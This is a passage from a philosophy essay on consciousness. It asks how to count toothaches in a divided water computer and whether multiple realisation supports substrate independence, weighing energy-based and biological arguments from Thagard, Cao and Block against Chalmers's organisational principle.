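If we count types, there is still only one toothache, because both halves are performing the same computation. But suppose a little water then goes astray in the front half, so that the two computations differ slightly. If a second toothache appears immediately, or once the difference passes some threshold, a tiny change has doubled the number after all. If it appears gradually, at some point there must be one and a half toothaches, and it is hard to say who has the half. Counting by type also implies that someone could reduce three people's slightly different pains to one by making their states exactly alike.

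Counting tokens is surely better, since that is how we count pains in people. It implies that a thin sheet could double the amount of pain, which is surprising but hardly refutes this way of counting. Once the sheet is in place there are two machines, each of which could run without the other, and nobody has shown that pain needs a fixed amount of matter.

Campero and colleagues raise the harder question of whether the sheet is needed at all. Before it goes in, the front and back of each stream are already moving in the same way. If they count as two machines even then, there were two toothaches from the start, or a thousand if thinner layers count too. Putnam's 1967 hypothesis ruled out pain in any organism with parts that each have the right organisation. But if undivided layers count as parts of that kind, the water computer as a whole feels nothing, and neither does either half, because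 each half contains thinner layers that would work too. Only the thinnest layer that still works could have a toothache. In such cases, proponents of integrated information theory have a rule, and look for the subsystem with the highest Φ. Someone who thinks experience depends on the program alone also needs a rule, because the program doesn't determine where one machine ends and the next begins.

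### Several materials or any material

Knives are multiply realised, because they can be made of several materials, such as steel, flint or glass. They are not substrate independent, which would mean that any material would do, because a knife can't be made of butter. Messages come much closer to substrate independence, because people can agree to let almost anything stand for anything else, but they can't make something feel pain by agreeing that it does. Maudlin observes that if minds depended only on computational structure, they could exist in "almost any stable material substrate", which is a far stronger claim than that they can exist in two or three.

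Evidence for multiple realisation is therefore not evidence for substrate independence. Bilingual patients may carry one meaning in two neural patterns, and crabs may produce one rhythm with different settings, but both use neurons. Even a conscious silicon brain would show only that one more material works. Chalmers's principle falls between the two claims, because it covers any material that can have the right organisation but leaves open which materials can.

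The philosopher Paul Thagard uses energy to argue against substrate independence. Every real system that processes information needs energy, and how much it needs depends on what it is made of. In one of Chalmers's hypothetical cases, surgeons replace neurons with people who communicate by radio. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and runs on roughly 20 watts. A resting person uses about 100 watts, so 10¹¹ people would use 10¹³ watts, around half of all the power humanity uses today. They would also be far too slow to catch a ball. This is a good reason to doubt that every material would work for a mind that has to survive in the world, but not to doubt that several would. It also doesn't show that the network of people would feel nothing if it had enough energy.

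Campero and colleagues summarise Rosa Cao's argument that a chip could do everything a neuron does only if it were very like a neuron. A neuron responds to many chemicals, in ways that vary from place to place and depend on its history, and it keeps changing its own connections. If Cao is right, Chalmers's principle could be true and still not apply to silicon, because no silicon brain could have the required organisation.

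Pelczar explains that Cao thinks biology matters because only living material can perform the necessary functions, while Block goes further and thinks biology may contribute something to consciousness beyond any function. In 2022, responding to an engineer who had decided that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient, Block pointed out that in the only systems we are sure are sentient, electrical signals turn into chemical ones and back again. He added, "We would be foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant." Kersten and a co-author reply to several proposals about what silicon systems lack, arguing that these proposals mix up intuitions about implementing a computation with intuitions about consciousness.

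Block's remark is a sensible caution, but the systems we are sure are conscious have much else in common. They are all warm, wet and descended from the same ancestors, and consciousness may not need every feature they share. Anaesthetics don't settle which features matter. Even xenon, which is chemically inert, removes consciousness at high concentrations, and scientists don't fully understand how such gases work. A drug that dulls a toothache also changes which signals neurons send, so its effect could be due to the chemistry, as Block would expect, or to the change in organisation, as Chalmers would.
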